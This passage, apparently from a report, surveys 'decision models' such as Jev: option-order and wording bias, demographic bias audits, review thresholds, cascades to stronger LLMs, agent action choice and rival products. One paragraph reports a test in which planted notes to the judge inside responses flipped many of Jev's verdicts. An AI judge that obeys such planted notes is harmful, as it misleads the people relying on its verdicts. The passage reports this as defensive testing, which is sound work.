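For unordered categories, a developer can use one Choice or a separate Noul for each option. The Nouls were better calibrated in the population study mentioned earlier. They also avoid a problem that *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) examines. If Jev gives a ticket 0.60 for "technical" and 0.20 for "billing", the odds between them are 3 to 1. Adding a "sales" option might take some probability from both, but the odds should stay at 3 to 1 because the ticket hasn't changed.

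In the study, every added option moved the odds between the correct answer and its closest rival by more than ordinary variation would explain, and the distortion grew each time the list doubled. In a softmax, the odds between two options depend only on their two scores, so if Jev uses one, the other options must be influencing those scores. Using separate Nouls removed the effect but lowered accuracy by about nine points, so a company that needs the best single answer is better off with a Choice. If it adds a department to the list, it should recheck any threshold it chose for the old list.

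### Option order

Tang and Zheng regard the option-name effect as a new case of a known problem. Researchers had already shown that an LLM's probabilities depend on how the labels are worded and where they appear in the list. Zhang and colleagues also found that position mattered when they reversed long lists. But of the 27 early papers that Tang and Zheng checked, only the one by Sun and colleagues tested whether option names mattered.

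Jev is steadier than many models, but not on every question. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) asked models questions about people and then swapped two of the three options. Depending on the subject, the swap changed 0.1% to 2.1% of Jev's choices and 22% to 33% of Laya's. None of Von's choices changed, because its designers built it to ignore the order of the options.

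Imperatrice and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked Jev to choose between two equally expensive safety programmes, one that eliminated a single risk and one that prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when it was listed last and 65.6% of the time when it was listed first. TypeSafe warns of the opposite tendency, to favour the first option.

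The same researchers wrote 30 new versions of the probability test in which Jev had to choose between a statement and a longer one that could not be more likely. It chose wrongly in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was right 52.3% of the time when the correct statement came first and 39.8% when it came second, so in this test it favoured the first option. Since the direction of the bias varies, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the first option's probability. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities is safer, and with Jev it costs very little.

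### Details that should not matter

Irrelevant or hostile text in the input can change a decision model's answer, so developers should control what goes into the state and shouldn't let the model alone trigger an action that could cause harm.

Even an irrelevant detail can measurably change Jev's answers. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the total of two dice, then asked it to sentence a shoplifter to between three and nine months. The average sentence was 6.34 months when the dice showed 2 and 6.81 when they showed 12. In an older experiment, legal professionals gave sentences 2.5 months longer after a dice total of 9 than after a total of 3. For Jev that difference was 0.3 months, which is much better than the legal professionals' result, though ideally there would be no difference.

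Wording can also move the probabilities without changing the choice. The researchers gave Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. Describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability Jev assigned to choosing the gamble by 34 percentage points on average, but Jev still chose the certain outcome in 485 of 500 responses. Jev would seem almost unaffected by the wording if only its choices were counted, but a program that acts when a probability crosses a threshold could still behave differently.

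### Answers without reasons

Willison was uncomfortable with Jev because it takes software further towards black boxes, systems whose workings nobody can inspect. If it marks a message as spam, the developer can't find out which part of the message was responsible. He hoped nobody would use it to rank job applicants, since the number it returned could conceal "all manner of unseen bias". He tested Jev by asking whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?". Cupertino, a wealthy suburb, came top, and East Palo Alto, long one of the area's poorer cities, came bottom.

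The experiment doesn't show what Jev based the ranking on. "Good" could mean safe, rich, pretty or well supplied with schools, and Willison didn't specify which. Similarly, if a company asks Jev whether an applicant is "good" without defining the word, Jev will return a number, but the company won't know what that number is based on.

Rao argues in VentureBeat that because Jev doesn't explain its answers, developers are responsible for supplying the context. He asked several models whether it would rain today. An LLM's reply identified the information it needed and explained its limits, while Jev returned only an answer. An LLM can also reply with a question about which city the user means. With Jev, the developer has to foresee that the question needs a place, a date and a forecast, and put them in the state. Rao describes Jev's reply as just true or false, but it also includes a probability.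 Even so, a developer couldn't tell from a probability of 0.30 whether Jev had used a forecast or lacked one.

Willison concedes that an LLM's explanation may not be accurate either. An LLM can give a respectable reason for a decision that depended on something else. Still, a reviewer can check the reasons it gives. If an LLM rejects an applicant for lacking a driving licence, the reviewer can look for the licence in the CV. With only a score of 0.31, the reviewer wouldn't know what to check.

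Splitting a judgment into smaller questions shows part of the reason for the result. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had Jev judge CVs on seven criteria, including required skills, experience, seniority and education, and combined the answers into a score out of 100. An employer can then see that an applicant lost points for experience, but not why Jev rated the experience as weak. A bias could affect that rating as easily as an overall score.

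Jev is cheap enough that a company can send it thousands of pairs of requests that differ in one detail and check whether the answers differ. Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for the 3,360 calls in their consistency test. Ul Haq and colleagues' calls to Jev cost $4.26 in total, compared with $290.87 for their calls to GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Direct tests for demographic bias

Employers haven't waited for such tests. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Jev is already used to score job candidates. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

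Ul Haq and colleagues ran the most relevant test. They took 572 real CVs without names, from 11 occupations, and added one line at the top, either a name or a statement such as "Gender: Female". Everything else stayed the same. These are some of the average changes in Jev's score, all statistically significant:

| Line added | Compared with | Difference (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: Female | Gender: Male | +0.12 |
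| Black name | White name | +0.24 |
| Hispanic name | White name | +0.18 |
| Asian name | White name | −0.11 |
| Origin: Africa | Origin: North America | +0.37 |

These differences are tiny, and most favour groups that employers have historically discriminated against. Jev's score for an unchanged CV typically varied by about 0.5 points between runs, so the differences show up only in averages over hundreds of CVs.

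They can still matter near a cut-off. Adding a man's name or a White name pushed 8.2% of the shortlisted CVs out of the top five for their job, compared with 2.9% when the researchers just reran Jev. The difference is about three CVs out of 55.

The LLMs were much less stable. When they ran again on the same CVs, about 30% of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist changed, as did 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Neither showed a significant demographic effect on scores, but with that much random variation, a bias as small as Jev's would be hard to detect. An applicant might reasonably object more to the random variation than to a bias that small.

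A ranking that treats men and women almost equally can still be a poor way to choose whom to interview. On a second set of CVs with known answers, Jev missed more than four in ten suitable candidates. Its AUC was 0.632, about the same as the two LLMs'.

Imperatrice and colleagues found similarly small effects when Jev recommended a first offer to a car buyer. They changed only the buyer's name, using 125 names, but for half of the 25,000 responses they also told Jev the buyer's ethnicity and gender. The largest clear difference was $12.30 on a price of about $29,500, in favour of Black customers.

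Mozo Quesada and colleagues audited Jev with BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes to answer questions. When the text didn't contain the answer, Jev correctly chose "can't tell" 99.5% of the time. But the remaining probability leaned towards the stereotype in all eleven categories. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, for example, Jev gave "can't tell" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the cook zero.

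When developers leave out the "can't tell" option, a model that would have abstained may give a confident, stereotyped answer instead, as happened in a study the audit cites. Jev's BBQ results may also overstate how well it avoids bias, since the benchmark has been public since 2022 and could have been in the training data. In the terrorism database, Jev almost never chose "Unknown".

The audit also reports that Jev has a mild "stereotype preference" on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs. That result is hard to interpret because Jev was asked which of two sentences was more stereotypical. A model could score highly just by recognising stereotypes, which a content moderator would want it to do.

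### What these tests can miss

A paired test gives good evidence about the detail that differs between the two versions. If only the name differs and the score moves consistently, the name caused the change. But the test covers only details that researchers think to vary. CVs also hint at a person's background through schools, clubs and career gaps, which Ul Haq and colleagues didn't vary. They used only two names for most groups, and a name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity.

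A paired test can't detect an error that affects both versions equally, such as the lean towards the Democrats in the simulated elections. To find such errors, a company needs to compare the decisions with real outcomes.

An audit's result may also depend on how the researchers ask. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe two earlier audits of Jev that seem to disagree. One found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, while the other, which covered Jev and Laya, found that swapping pronouns changed 1% to 18% of verdicts about people in various occupations. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) had five language models judge identical applications for jobs, loans and medical care by rating them, answering yes or no, or ranking four at a time. The format could matter as much as the applicant's apparent race or gender. An employer should therefore use CVs like those it receives to test the exact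 questions, options and thresholds it plans to use, and test again whenever it changes any of them.

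## Putting decisions to work in software and agents

A decision model can't write a reply, do arithmetic or plan ahead, so software that uses one needs other parts too. *Stop asking the reasoning model to decide everything*, by the programmer Jeremy Daly, proposes that ordinary code apply the rules a company already knows, while a search of the company's documents supplies what it has learned from earlier work. A decision model would make the small judgments, and a reasoning LLM would handle the rest. An agent would still coordinate the work, but it would no longer send every question to the reasoning LLM, which is the most expensive part.

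### Checking whether code is ready to release

Daly's example is a change to a web service. Someone has added code that checks incoming requests, using an open-source library. Before the change goes live, the system has to settle several questions:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Is this version of the library on the approved list? | code |
| Did the automated tests pass? | code |
| How does the team usually check requests? | a search of its conventions |
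| Do the tests cover the bad inputs named in the requirements? | Jev |
| What should happen if the change conflicts with an existing pattern? | a reasoning LLM or a person |

Daly tried the test-coverage question on a small sign-up service he invented. The requirements called for tests of a missing email address, a malformed one and a valid sign-up. He made one version with all three tests and another without the test for malformed addresses. Both passed every test they contained, so a rule that only checks whether tests pass would treat both the same. Detecting the missing test requires comparing the tests with the requirements.

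Daly's 23 calls to Jev, including some for a different task, cost about a tenth of a cent in total. At that price, an agent can repeat the check after every meaningful change, while it still has time to add the missing test. Ordinary code then acts on the answers. It blocks the release if a rule is broken, sends the agent back to search if evidence is missing, and refers gaps in the tests to the reasoning LLM or a person.

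Jev's usual variation between identical requests nearly changed the outcome. One confidence figure ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 over three repeats, and Daly's threshold for review was 0.8. His test used only one invented service, so it shows how the parts fit together but not how often Jev would miss a gap in real software.

### Finding duplicate records

The same division works in a data pipeline. To answer Kerner's question of whether two donor records describe the same person, a charity with 100,000 records would need about 5 billion requests to compare every pair. At 250 tokens per request, even Jev would cost about $52,500.

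Code can remove most of that work by merging records with the same name and email address and ignoring pairs that have no surname, postcode or phone number in common. If 200,000 pairs remain, Jev can judge them all for about $2.10. Each request contains both records and a Noul asking whether they belong to one person. The code then merges the pairs with a high probability, leaves those with a low probability separate, and lists the rest for staff to check.

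The code also has to check for contradictions. Jev compares each pair separately, so it may match record A with B and B with C but not A with C. Those three records should go on the staff list too, whatever their probabilities.

The length of that list can vary widely with the question. For the Texas crash reports, Tang and Zheng write that people would need to review 0.8% of the flagged records to reach 90% precision for all the factors together, but as many as 72% for some individual factors.

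### When to accept an answer

Both examples need a threshold, and the right one depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970, in research on pattern recognition. Suppose the top answer has a probability p of being right, a wrong answer costs E, and a review costs R and always finds the right answer. Accepting the answer costs (1 − p) × E on average, so it is no dearer than a review when:

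(1 − p) × E ≤ R

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p ≥ 1 − R/E

If sending a ticket to the wrong department costs $2 and a review costs $0.30, the threshold is 1 − 0.30/2, or 0.85:

| Chance that the answer is right | Average cost of accepting | Cost of review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $0.10 | $0.30 | accept |
| 0.90 | $0.20 | $0.30 | accept |
| 0.85 | $0.30 | $0.30 | no difference |
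| 0.80 | $0.40 | $0.30 | review |

A developer who applied the 0.85 threshold to Jev's rescaled confidence figure, instead of the top probability, would pay for many unnecessary reviews.

The rule also depends on calibration. Suppose Jev marks 10,000 tickets at 0.90, but only 80% of its answers are right. The company accepts them all because it expects mistakes to cost $0.20 per ticket, or $2,000. Instead, they cost $0.40 per ticket, or $4,000, when reviewing every ticket would have cost $3,000. Underconfidence also wastes money. If answers marked 0.80 are right 90% of the time, the company pays $0.30 to review each one when accepting it would cost $0.20 on average.

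Chow's rule in this form treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong. When the desk judges a ticket's urgency, it can page an engineer needlessly, at a cost of F, or miss an urgent ticket, at a cost of M. If Jev gives "urgent" a probability of p, paging costs (1 − p) × F on average and waiting costs p × M, so paging is cheaper when p is above F/(F + M). If a needless page costs $10 and a missed urgent ticket costs $90, the desk should page whenever p is above 0.10. A threshold of 0.9 would make sense only if a needless page cost nine times as much as a missed urgent ticket.

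Because reviewers also make mistakes, a review by someone who is right with probability r costs R + (1 − r) × E on average, and the threshold falls to r − R/E. With the $2 error and $0.30 review, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80. If an LLM does the review for about a cent, R/E is tiny, and whether to request a review depends almost entirely on whether the LLM is more likely than Jev to be right about that case.

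### Escalating to a stronger LLM

Developers often have one AI model judge another's work, for example to choose the better of two replies. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compares Jev with sixteen other judges, including GPT-6 Astra, which charged 277 times as much. Jev matched GPT-6 on ordinary comparisons but fell far behind on harder ones:

| Test | Jev | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs of replies (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
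| Whether supplied evidence supports an answer (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Pairs that test correctness in maths, code and logic (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Pairs whose worse reply is more elaborate (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 90.1% |

As with arithmetic, Jev did badly where a judge has to work out the answer instead of finding it in the text. Faulty benchmark labels don't explain the JudgeBench gap. A team member who couldn't see the labels or which model gave which verdict reviewed 69 disputed items, agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one, and found the other 11 undecidable.

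Jev's probabilities were a fairly good guide to which of its verdicts were reliable. In 3,744 of 4,850 judgments, Jev gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9. It was right in 94.7% of these, compared with 94.4% for GPT-6. In the remaining 1,106, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. The researchers therefore accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6, an arrangement called a cascade. To reduce the effect of order, they had Jev judge each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

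| Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 pairs, replayed from stored answers | 31.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| 510 of the same pairs, run live | 46.5% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| 570 new and harder pairs, run live | 74.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The 510 live pairs included a much larger share of JudgeBench items, which is why more of them needed GPT-6. The 0.6-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The cascade's median time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone, but an escalated pair took 2.50 seconds because it had to wait for both models.

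The last row is the best test of the method, because the researchers fixed the whole procedure before calling any model. Jev alone scored only 76.1% on these pairs. The cascade still matched GPT-6's score, but it escalated about three quarters of the pairs, so it saved a quarter of the fee. A company whose cases are mostly difficult can expect a similarly small saving.

A cascade also needs a carefully chosen threshold. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the selection rule gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. In simulations, choosing the cheapest threshold that seemed to lose no more than two points on a labelled sample led to larger losses 40% to 50% of the time. A more cautious rule, which allowed for the small size of the sample, exceeded the two-point limit about 5% of the time with roughly 100 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each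 kind of work reduced that rate to 0.6%.

No threshold could make Jev, GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5.4 reliable at spotting false statements in general prose without a reference text. All three did little better than guessing but were very confident, with an average top probability above 0.9.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested the same idea in the autumn with Jev 1.14 and a decision model from Perplexity, sending uncertain cases to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, a test of whether replies follow instructions, the two cascades scored 90.7% and 91.7% while escalating 10% and 17% of cases, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. On JudgeBench, they escalated 41% and 60% of cases and still scored two to three points below Opus.

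A reasoning LLM can also help before Jev decides. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer for each question, then asked Jev whether each response agreed with it. Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. This approach saves the most money when many responses share a reference. To choose the best of 16 responses, one reference and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent, while having GPT-5.6 judge them all with reasoning cost 8.3 cents. The chosen response was correct for 90.8% of the questions with Jev and 91.2% with GPT-5.6.

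Anyone who uses Jev to judge text from strangers should first test it against manipulation. When Subramanian inserted a note to the judge in the wrong response of each pair, 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts changed. The rate was 2.3% or lower for the four main LLM judges. Across the 14 decision models it ranged from zero to 49%, so a company can't assume that one decision model resists such notes because another does.

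Cascades have also saved money on labelling text. Tang and Zheng report that in Ibrahim and Zaki's social-science study, cascades matched the LLM's accuracy at 27% to 56% of its cost.

### When both models make the same mistake

Escalation can only correct an error if the stronger model gets that case right. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong, so it was worth consulting. Rao and Callison-Burch found much less to gain from escalation in their grading study, where models followed rubrics (written descriptions of what earns each grade).

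Jev was compared with three cheap LLMs, each on nine sets of texts. It did significantly worse in only 4 of the 27 comparisons and significantly better in 4, and the LLMs cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev by itself was often a good substitute for a cheap LLM judge.

To test whether the LLMs could catch Jev's mistakes, the researchers took its 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales. The three LLMs repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, or 96%. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating the wrong answer 94.8% of the time.

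Some of these may not be real errors. Among the 72 cases that several people had graded, the graders disagreed on 62. But the models also shared tendencies that the human graders lacked. On essays by people learning English, 36.3% of the human grades were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the LLMs. Sending such an essay from Jev to an LLM therefore doesn't correct the harsh grading.

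With the cheaper LLMs and thresholds chosen on separate texts, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average. On seven of the nine sets, though, a cascade matched the best LLM at less than half the cost.

Before building a cascade, a company can check whether Jev and the stronger model make the same mistakes. It can gather enough labelled cases that Jev got wrong and count how many the stronger model gets right. If it gets few right, people may be a better choice for reviewing the uncertain cases, or the instructions may need examples of what each grade looks like.

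### Choosing an agent's next action

An agent has to make a series of decisions, such as which tool to use and whether it has finished. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) built an agent in which Jev picks the next action from a list. If Jev's confidence is at least 0.5, the program carries out the action. If Jev's confidence is lower, or the step requires new text, a strong LLM takes over.

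On 100 tasks that the researchers designed, this agent succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the strong LLM alone, and called the strong LLM 72.7% less often. Jev replaced 99% of the calls that chose a tool but only 28% of those that dealt with asking the user for clarification.

The results were less favourable on τ²-bench, an outside benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent has to follow a company's policies and make changes to its records, and the benchmark checks the records at the end. Because Jev can't write messages or fill in the details of an action, Wu and Lim added a cheap LLM to do that. They also tested the cheap LLM without Jev, letting it decide for itself when to call the strong one. Each system attempted the same 60 tasks:

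| System | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong LLM alone | 90.0% | $0.211 |
| Cheap LLM alone | 76.7% | $0.019 |
| Cheap LLM that calls the strong one | 91.7% | $0.041 |
| Jev, with the cheap and strong LLMs | 85.0% | $0.057 |

The two cascades differ by only four successful tasks, which could be chance, but the version with Jev cost 39% more and showed no sign of doing better. The researchers found no wrongly chosen actions in any run, including those without Jev, so a specialised model for choosing actions had no such errors to correct. A developer should therefore try a cheap LLM that can ask for help before adding a decision model. Tang and Zheng recommend the same comparison for any system that passes Jev's uncertain answers to a stronger model.

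Jev was also much better at choosing an action than at deciding whether to act. On another public test, it picked the right software function in 98.4% of 1,800 cases, but correctly judged whether any function was needed in only 52 of 100. An agent that handles orders might identify "cancel order" as the relevant function but fail to notice that the customer has only asked what cancelling would cost.

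Overall accuracy can hide this risk. In an experiment with 240 decisions, Wu and Lim varied one of the tempting wrong options. In half of the cases, that option was to gather more information, and in the other half, it was to take an irreversible step. Jev's accuracy was almost the same, at 84.2% and 83.3%, but irreversible mistakes rose from 1.7% of decisions to 10.0%. Under Chow's rule, an irreversible step needs a higher threshold than a harmless search, even in the same list of options, because its E is much larger.

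### How small errors add up

An agent can fail often even if each of its decisions is very reliable. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, the chance of getting them all right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 99% per step, the chance rises to 82%, and reaching 90% takes about 99.5% per step. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents often do better, because errors may cluster in a few difficult tasks and because agents can recover from some errors, such as an unnecessary search. They usually can't reverse others, such as a refund paid to the wrong customer.

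Choosing one step at a time can also go wrong even when no single step is obviously bad. Tang and Zheng describe a match of the strategy game StarCraft II in which Jev picked each action without a planner and never saved enough resources for a later expansion. This was only one match, and the software hid actions that Jev didn't yet have the resources to take, which may have contributed.

Duan and colleagues measured the effect on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In the ordinary version, the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose each action and wrote the details. In the other, Jev chose every action and DeepSeek wrote only the details and the messages. They ran each task once:

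| | DeepSeek alone | Jev and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Success, shop | 86.1% | 73.9% |
| Success, airline | 58.0% | 48.0% |
| Success, overall | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Median time per task | 267 s | 161 s |
| Time exceeded by the slowest 5% | 695 s | 816 s |

The typical task finished 40% sooner, but the agent's success rate fell from 77.6% to 66.1%. The average task took about 13 turns with either system, so an extra 1.2% chance per turn of a mistake that ruins the task would be enough to cause that drop. An error rate that small would be hard to notice in a test of individual decisions.

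The slowest tasks became slower because many of them were failures. After choosing the wrong action or getting wrong details from DeepSeek, the agent looked things up again, tried to recover and repeated steps, and some tasks ran out of time. Jev's faster choices saved time when tasks went well, but a customer whose task went badly could wait longer than before and still not get what they asked for.

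## Competing products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others

In the customer-service agents described above, Jev chose the actions and another company's LLM wrote the messages. By late October 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft offered decision models alongside their LLMs, so a developer could get both from one supplier. Amazon, Cloudflare, Perplexity and several smaller companies had also released decision models.

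### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI presented its Decisions API at its developer day on 29 September, two weeks after Jev's release. Programs can call the service much as they call Jev. A public beta followed on 6 October, and OpenAI opened the service to all customers on 22 October. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, citing TechCrunch, reports in *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026) that Nikunj Handa, who leads API products at OpenAI, said seeing Jev made his team realise how many uses such models could have.

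The team used GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's existing low-cost LLM, instead of training a new model, and changed how it runs so that it answers faster and costs less. Handa said response times on some tasks fell from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds. He added that OpenAI might later train a model specifically for decisions.

Luna was a strong starting point, since it had outscored Jev on JEVal without reasoning. But in that test Luna wrote its answers as text, so the Decisions API may not score as well. Handa also praised Luna's calibration, particularly on image classification. On JEVal, which has no images, Luna's written probabilities were less reliable than Jev's.

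Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found the new interface very similar to Jev's. The three answer types match exactly, apart from one name:

| | Jev | Decisions API |
|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | Noul | predicate |
| Which option fits? | Choice | choice |
| Where on a scale? | Score | score |
| Images | experimental since October | yes |
| Questions per request | as many as fit in the token limit | up to 400 |
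| Price per million input tokens | $0.042 | $0.10 |
| Price of output | free | free |

The limit of 400 questions is twice what the beta allowed. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the company has also connected the service to GPT-Live, its real-time voice conversation product, and can run the model in the United States or the European Union. The choice of location can determine whether a company that must keep its customers' data in Europe is able to use the service.

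At list prices, Parikh's 400,000 short requests would cost $10 with OpenAI and $4.20 with Jev. OpenAI can still be cheaper when the requests have a lot of text in common, because it charges only $0.01 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and stored. Suppose each request includes the same long returns policy, which makes up 80% of the input. With every repeat at the lower price, 100 million tokens would cost:

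(80 × $0.01) + (20 × $0.10) = $2.80

OpenAI costs less than TypeSafe once stored text makes up about 64% of the input, assuming TypeSafe charges full price for repeated text.

### What OpenAI's first customers reported

*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes five companies that tried the service. Their results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose the quotations, and none of the companies gave a comparison with Jev.

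Box, which stores and manages documents for businesses, used the service to decide where insurance certificates should go next. Box product manager Biswaroop Palit said the service chose routes about five times as fast as OpenAI's ordinary interface, with the same accuracy. The evaluation had 30 cases, too few to rule out a sizeable loss of accuracy.

Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems, has agents that repair faults by running commands. It uses the Decisions API to score the risk of each command before the agent runs it, much like the `git push --force` check described earlier. The engineer AJ Stuyvenberg said that accuracy was comparable to that of available frontier models and that the p95, the time within which 95% of requests finish, was 40 times faster. Repairs have to wait for these checks, so a few very slow ones could delay urgent work.

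Ramp, a financial software company, compared the service with GPT-6 Luna itself at identifying which tasks its AI spending had paid for. It reported that the service was four times as fast and no less accurate, but only 30% cheaper. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, reported a 95th-percentile latency below 280 milliseconds and a 90% lower cost per call than its previous approach. The language-learning company Speak cut the wait before the next action in a voice lesson from 1.4 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

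Handa wants to cut the response time to about 60 milliseconds, which might let developers run the model on every frame of a video. At that speed, a program that waits for each answer before sending the next frame could check about 17 frames a second. Films usually have 24, so the program would have to check more than one frame at a time to keep up.

### Microsoft-Decision-1

Microsoft released its own decision model less than a month after Jev. According to *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026), the company started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open LLM with nine billion parameters, and trained it further to score the allowed answers in a single pass. Microsoft plans to replace Qwen with its own models and OpenAI's.

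Microsoft-Decision-1 answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, gives ratings, and can grade an AI's reply or action against a rubric. Customers can use it through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers, or through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Its advertised price is $0.042 per million input tokens, the same as Jev's.

That price is relevant to whether TypeSafe sells Jev below cost. Microsoft evidently considers it acceptable for a nine-billion-parameter model, which is fairly small. But Microsoft can afford to lose money on a new product even more easily than TypeSafe can, and Jev may be a larger model.

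Microsoft says Decision-1 had the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks, with almost 150,000 questions excluded from its training data. It also says the model ran 2.5 times as fast as the runner-up, H2O-Lightning-4B, and about 35 times as fast as GPT-6 Sol. The test is large, so chance is unlikely to explain a clear lead. However, Microsoft ran the comparison itself, and Smith notes that independent evidence is still limited. The GPT-6 Sol comparison also has the same weakness as TypeSafe's own speed claims, because a model that doesn't generate text can easily be faster than a large LLM.

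Smith also warns that a decision model can inherit mistakes from the larger models its developers use to train or evaluate it. If an LLM wrongly labeled every angry message as urgent, a decision model trained on those labels could make the same mistake, and a test based on them would mark its answers correct.

### Amazon, Cloudflare, Perplexity and Liquid AI

Amazon's model, Strands Decider 2B, is for developers who prefer to run a decision model themselves. A VentureBeat headline presents it as a free, open-source "Jev killer". The "2B" indicates about two billion parameters, which take up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes each, little enough for many ordinary laptops. A model this small may be considerably less accurate than larger ones, as the smaller versions of Kev were on JEVal.

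Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, offers two models, Clef and Clef Flash. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, offers Perplexity Decider. Subramanian's cascades included both Jev and a Perplexity model.

Liquid AI announced d1-ultra one day after TypeSafe released Jev 1.14. *TypeSafe AI 发布 Jev 1.14 决策模型一天后， 遭 Liquid AI d1-ultra 全面超车* (杨, 2026) reports that Liquid AI called it the best decision model in the world. In Liquid AI's published results, d1-ultra beat Jev 1.14 on all eight types of task and did better overall than another rival, vLLM Semantic Router d3. Days earlier, Microsoft had claimed the highest accuracy in its own tests. Each company chose its own tests and comparison models, so both claims could be accurate without showing which model is better.

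### Decision models inside databases

Many companies keep their support tickets and customer records in a data platform such as Databricks or Snowflake. If the platform has a decision model, an analyst can call the model from an ordinary database query, without writing a program to send the records elsewhere. Kerner describes several ways platforms have added one.

Databricks customers can run SemIf-OpenJev, a community project that reads option probabilities from an existing open LLM, on Databricks' servers. They can also call a new function, `ai_decide`, which was in beta in October. Databricks says the model behind it is compatible with TypeSafe's API, so software written for Jev should need few changes to use it.

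Snowflake built its own model, Snowflake Decision, and was testing it with selected customers in October. The model runs inside Snowflake's security perimeter, under the existing rules on who can see the data. Snowflake also plans a faster version. Pavan Pothukuchi, who heads its AI platform, advises customers to use a plain database rule wherever one can make the decision, because it is cheaper and they know exactly what it does.

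MotherDuck and Astronomer chose to support Jev itself, and both published tests:

| Task | Jev | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 news articles, four topics (MotherDuck) | 40 seconds, $0.50 | an OpenAI model: almost 32 minutes, $37.58 |
| 4,000 job titles (Astronomer) | 66 seconds, $0.16 | Snowflake's AI_CLASSIFY: $11 to $21 (estimate) |

On the news articles, Jev was 89% accurate and the OpenAI model 88%, so the OpenAI model cost much more without being more accurate. Astronomer regularly sorts about 250,000 job titles with AI_CLASSIFY. At the rates in its test, that would cost roughly $690 to $1,300, compared with $10 for Jev. Kerner's account includes no accuracy figure from Astronomer, and a company would need one before switching.

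Stephanie Walter, an analyst at HyperFRAME Research, told Kerner that such comparisons should include conventional machine learning and simple rules as well as expensive LLMs.

### Future Shock's comparison of five models

*When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) describes tests in which Future Shock, a small publisher with a newsletter about AI, compared Jev with simple rules. The tests also covered Microsoft-Decision-1, Clef, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, although not every test included every model.

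The newsletter's staff can review only some of each day's stories, so they want the important ones at the top of the list. The first test used 220 old stories, 79 of which the newsletter's earlier process had marked as important. Each system ranked the stories, and the testers counted how many of the 79 were in the top half. A random order would put about 40 there.

| Ranking | Important stories in the top 110 |
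|---|---|
| Future Shock's first stored score | 64 |
| Future Shock's second stored score | 57 |
| Perplexity Decider | 56 |
| Jev (saved answers) | 49 |

The best score may have been based on information that the models didn't receive. The labels also came from the newsletter's own process, which could favour the newsletter's scores. These problems matter less for the comparison between Perplexity Decider and Jev, but that comparison used old Jev answers that the newsletter had saved.

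A second test compared Jev 1.14 with the newsletter's current scoring rules, which are ordinary code. Of 169 stories, 59 were important, and the review queue had room for 85. The rules found 50 of the important stories and Jev found 39, while random selection would have found about 30. Zinner excluded 51 stories because they had records from several sources, which may have changed the mix of stories, and the labels again came from past editorial decisions. Zinner concluded that Future Shock had no reason to replace its rules.

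In another test, the models had to judge whether the facts in each case were sufficient to apply a given rule. Clef Flash was the best at ranking the answerable cases above the unanswerable ones. But it gave all 120 answerable cases a score below 0.5, the threshold Zinner had fixed in advance, so a program using that threshold would have rejected every one.

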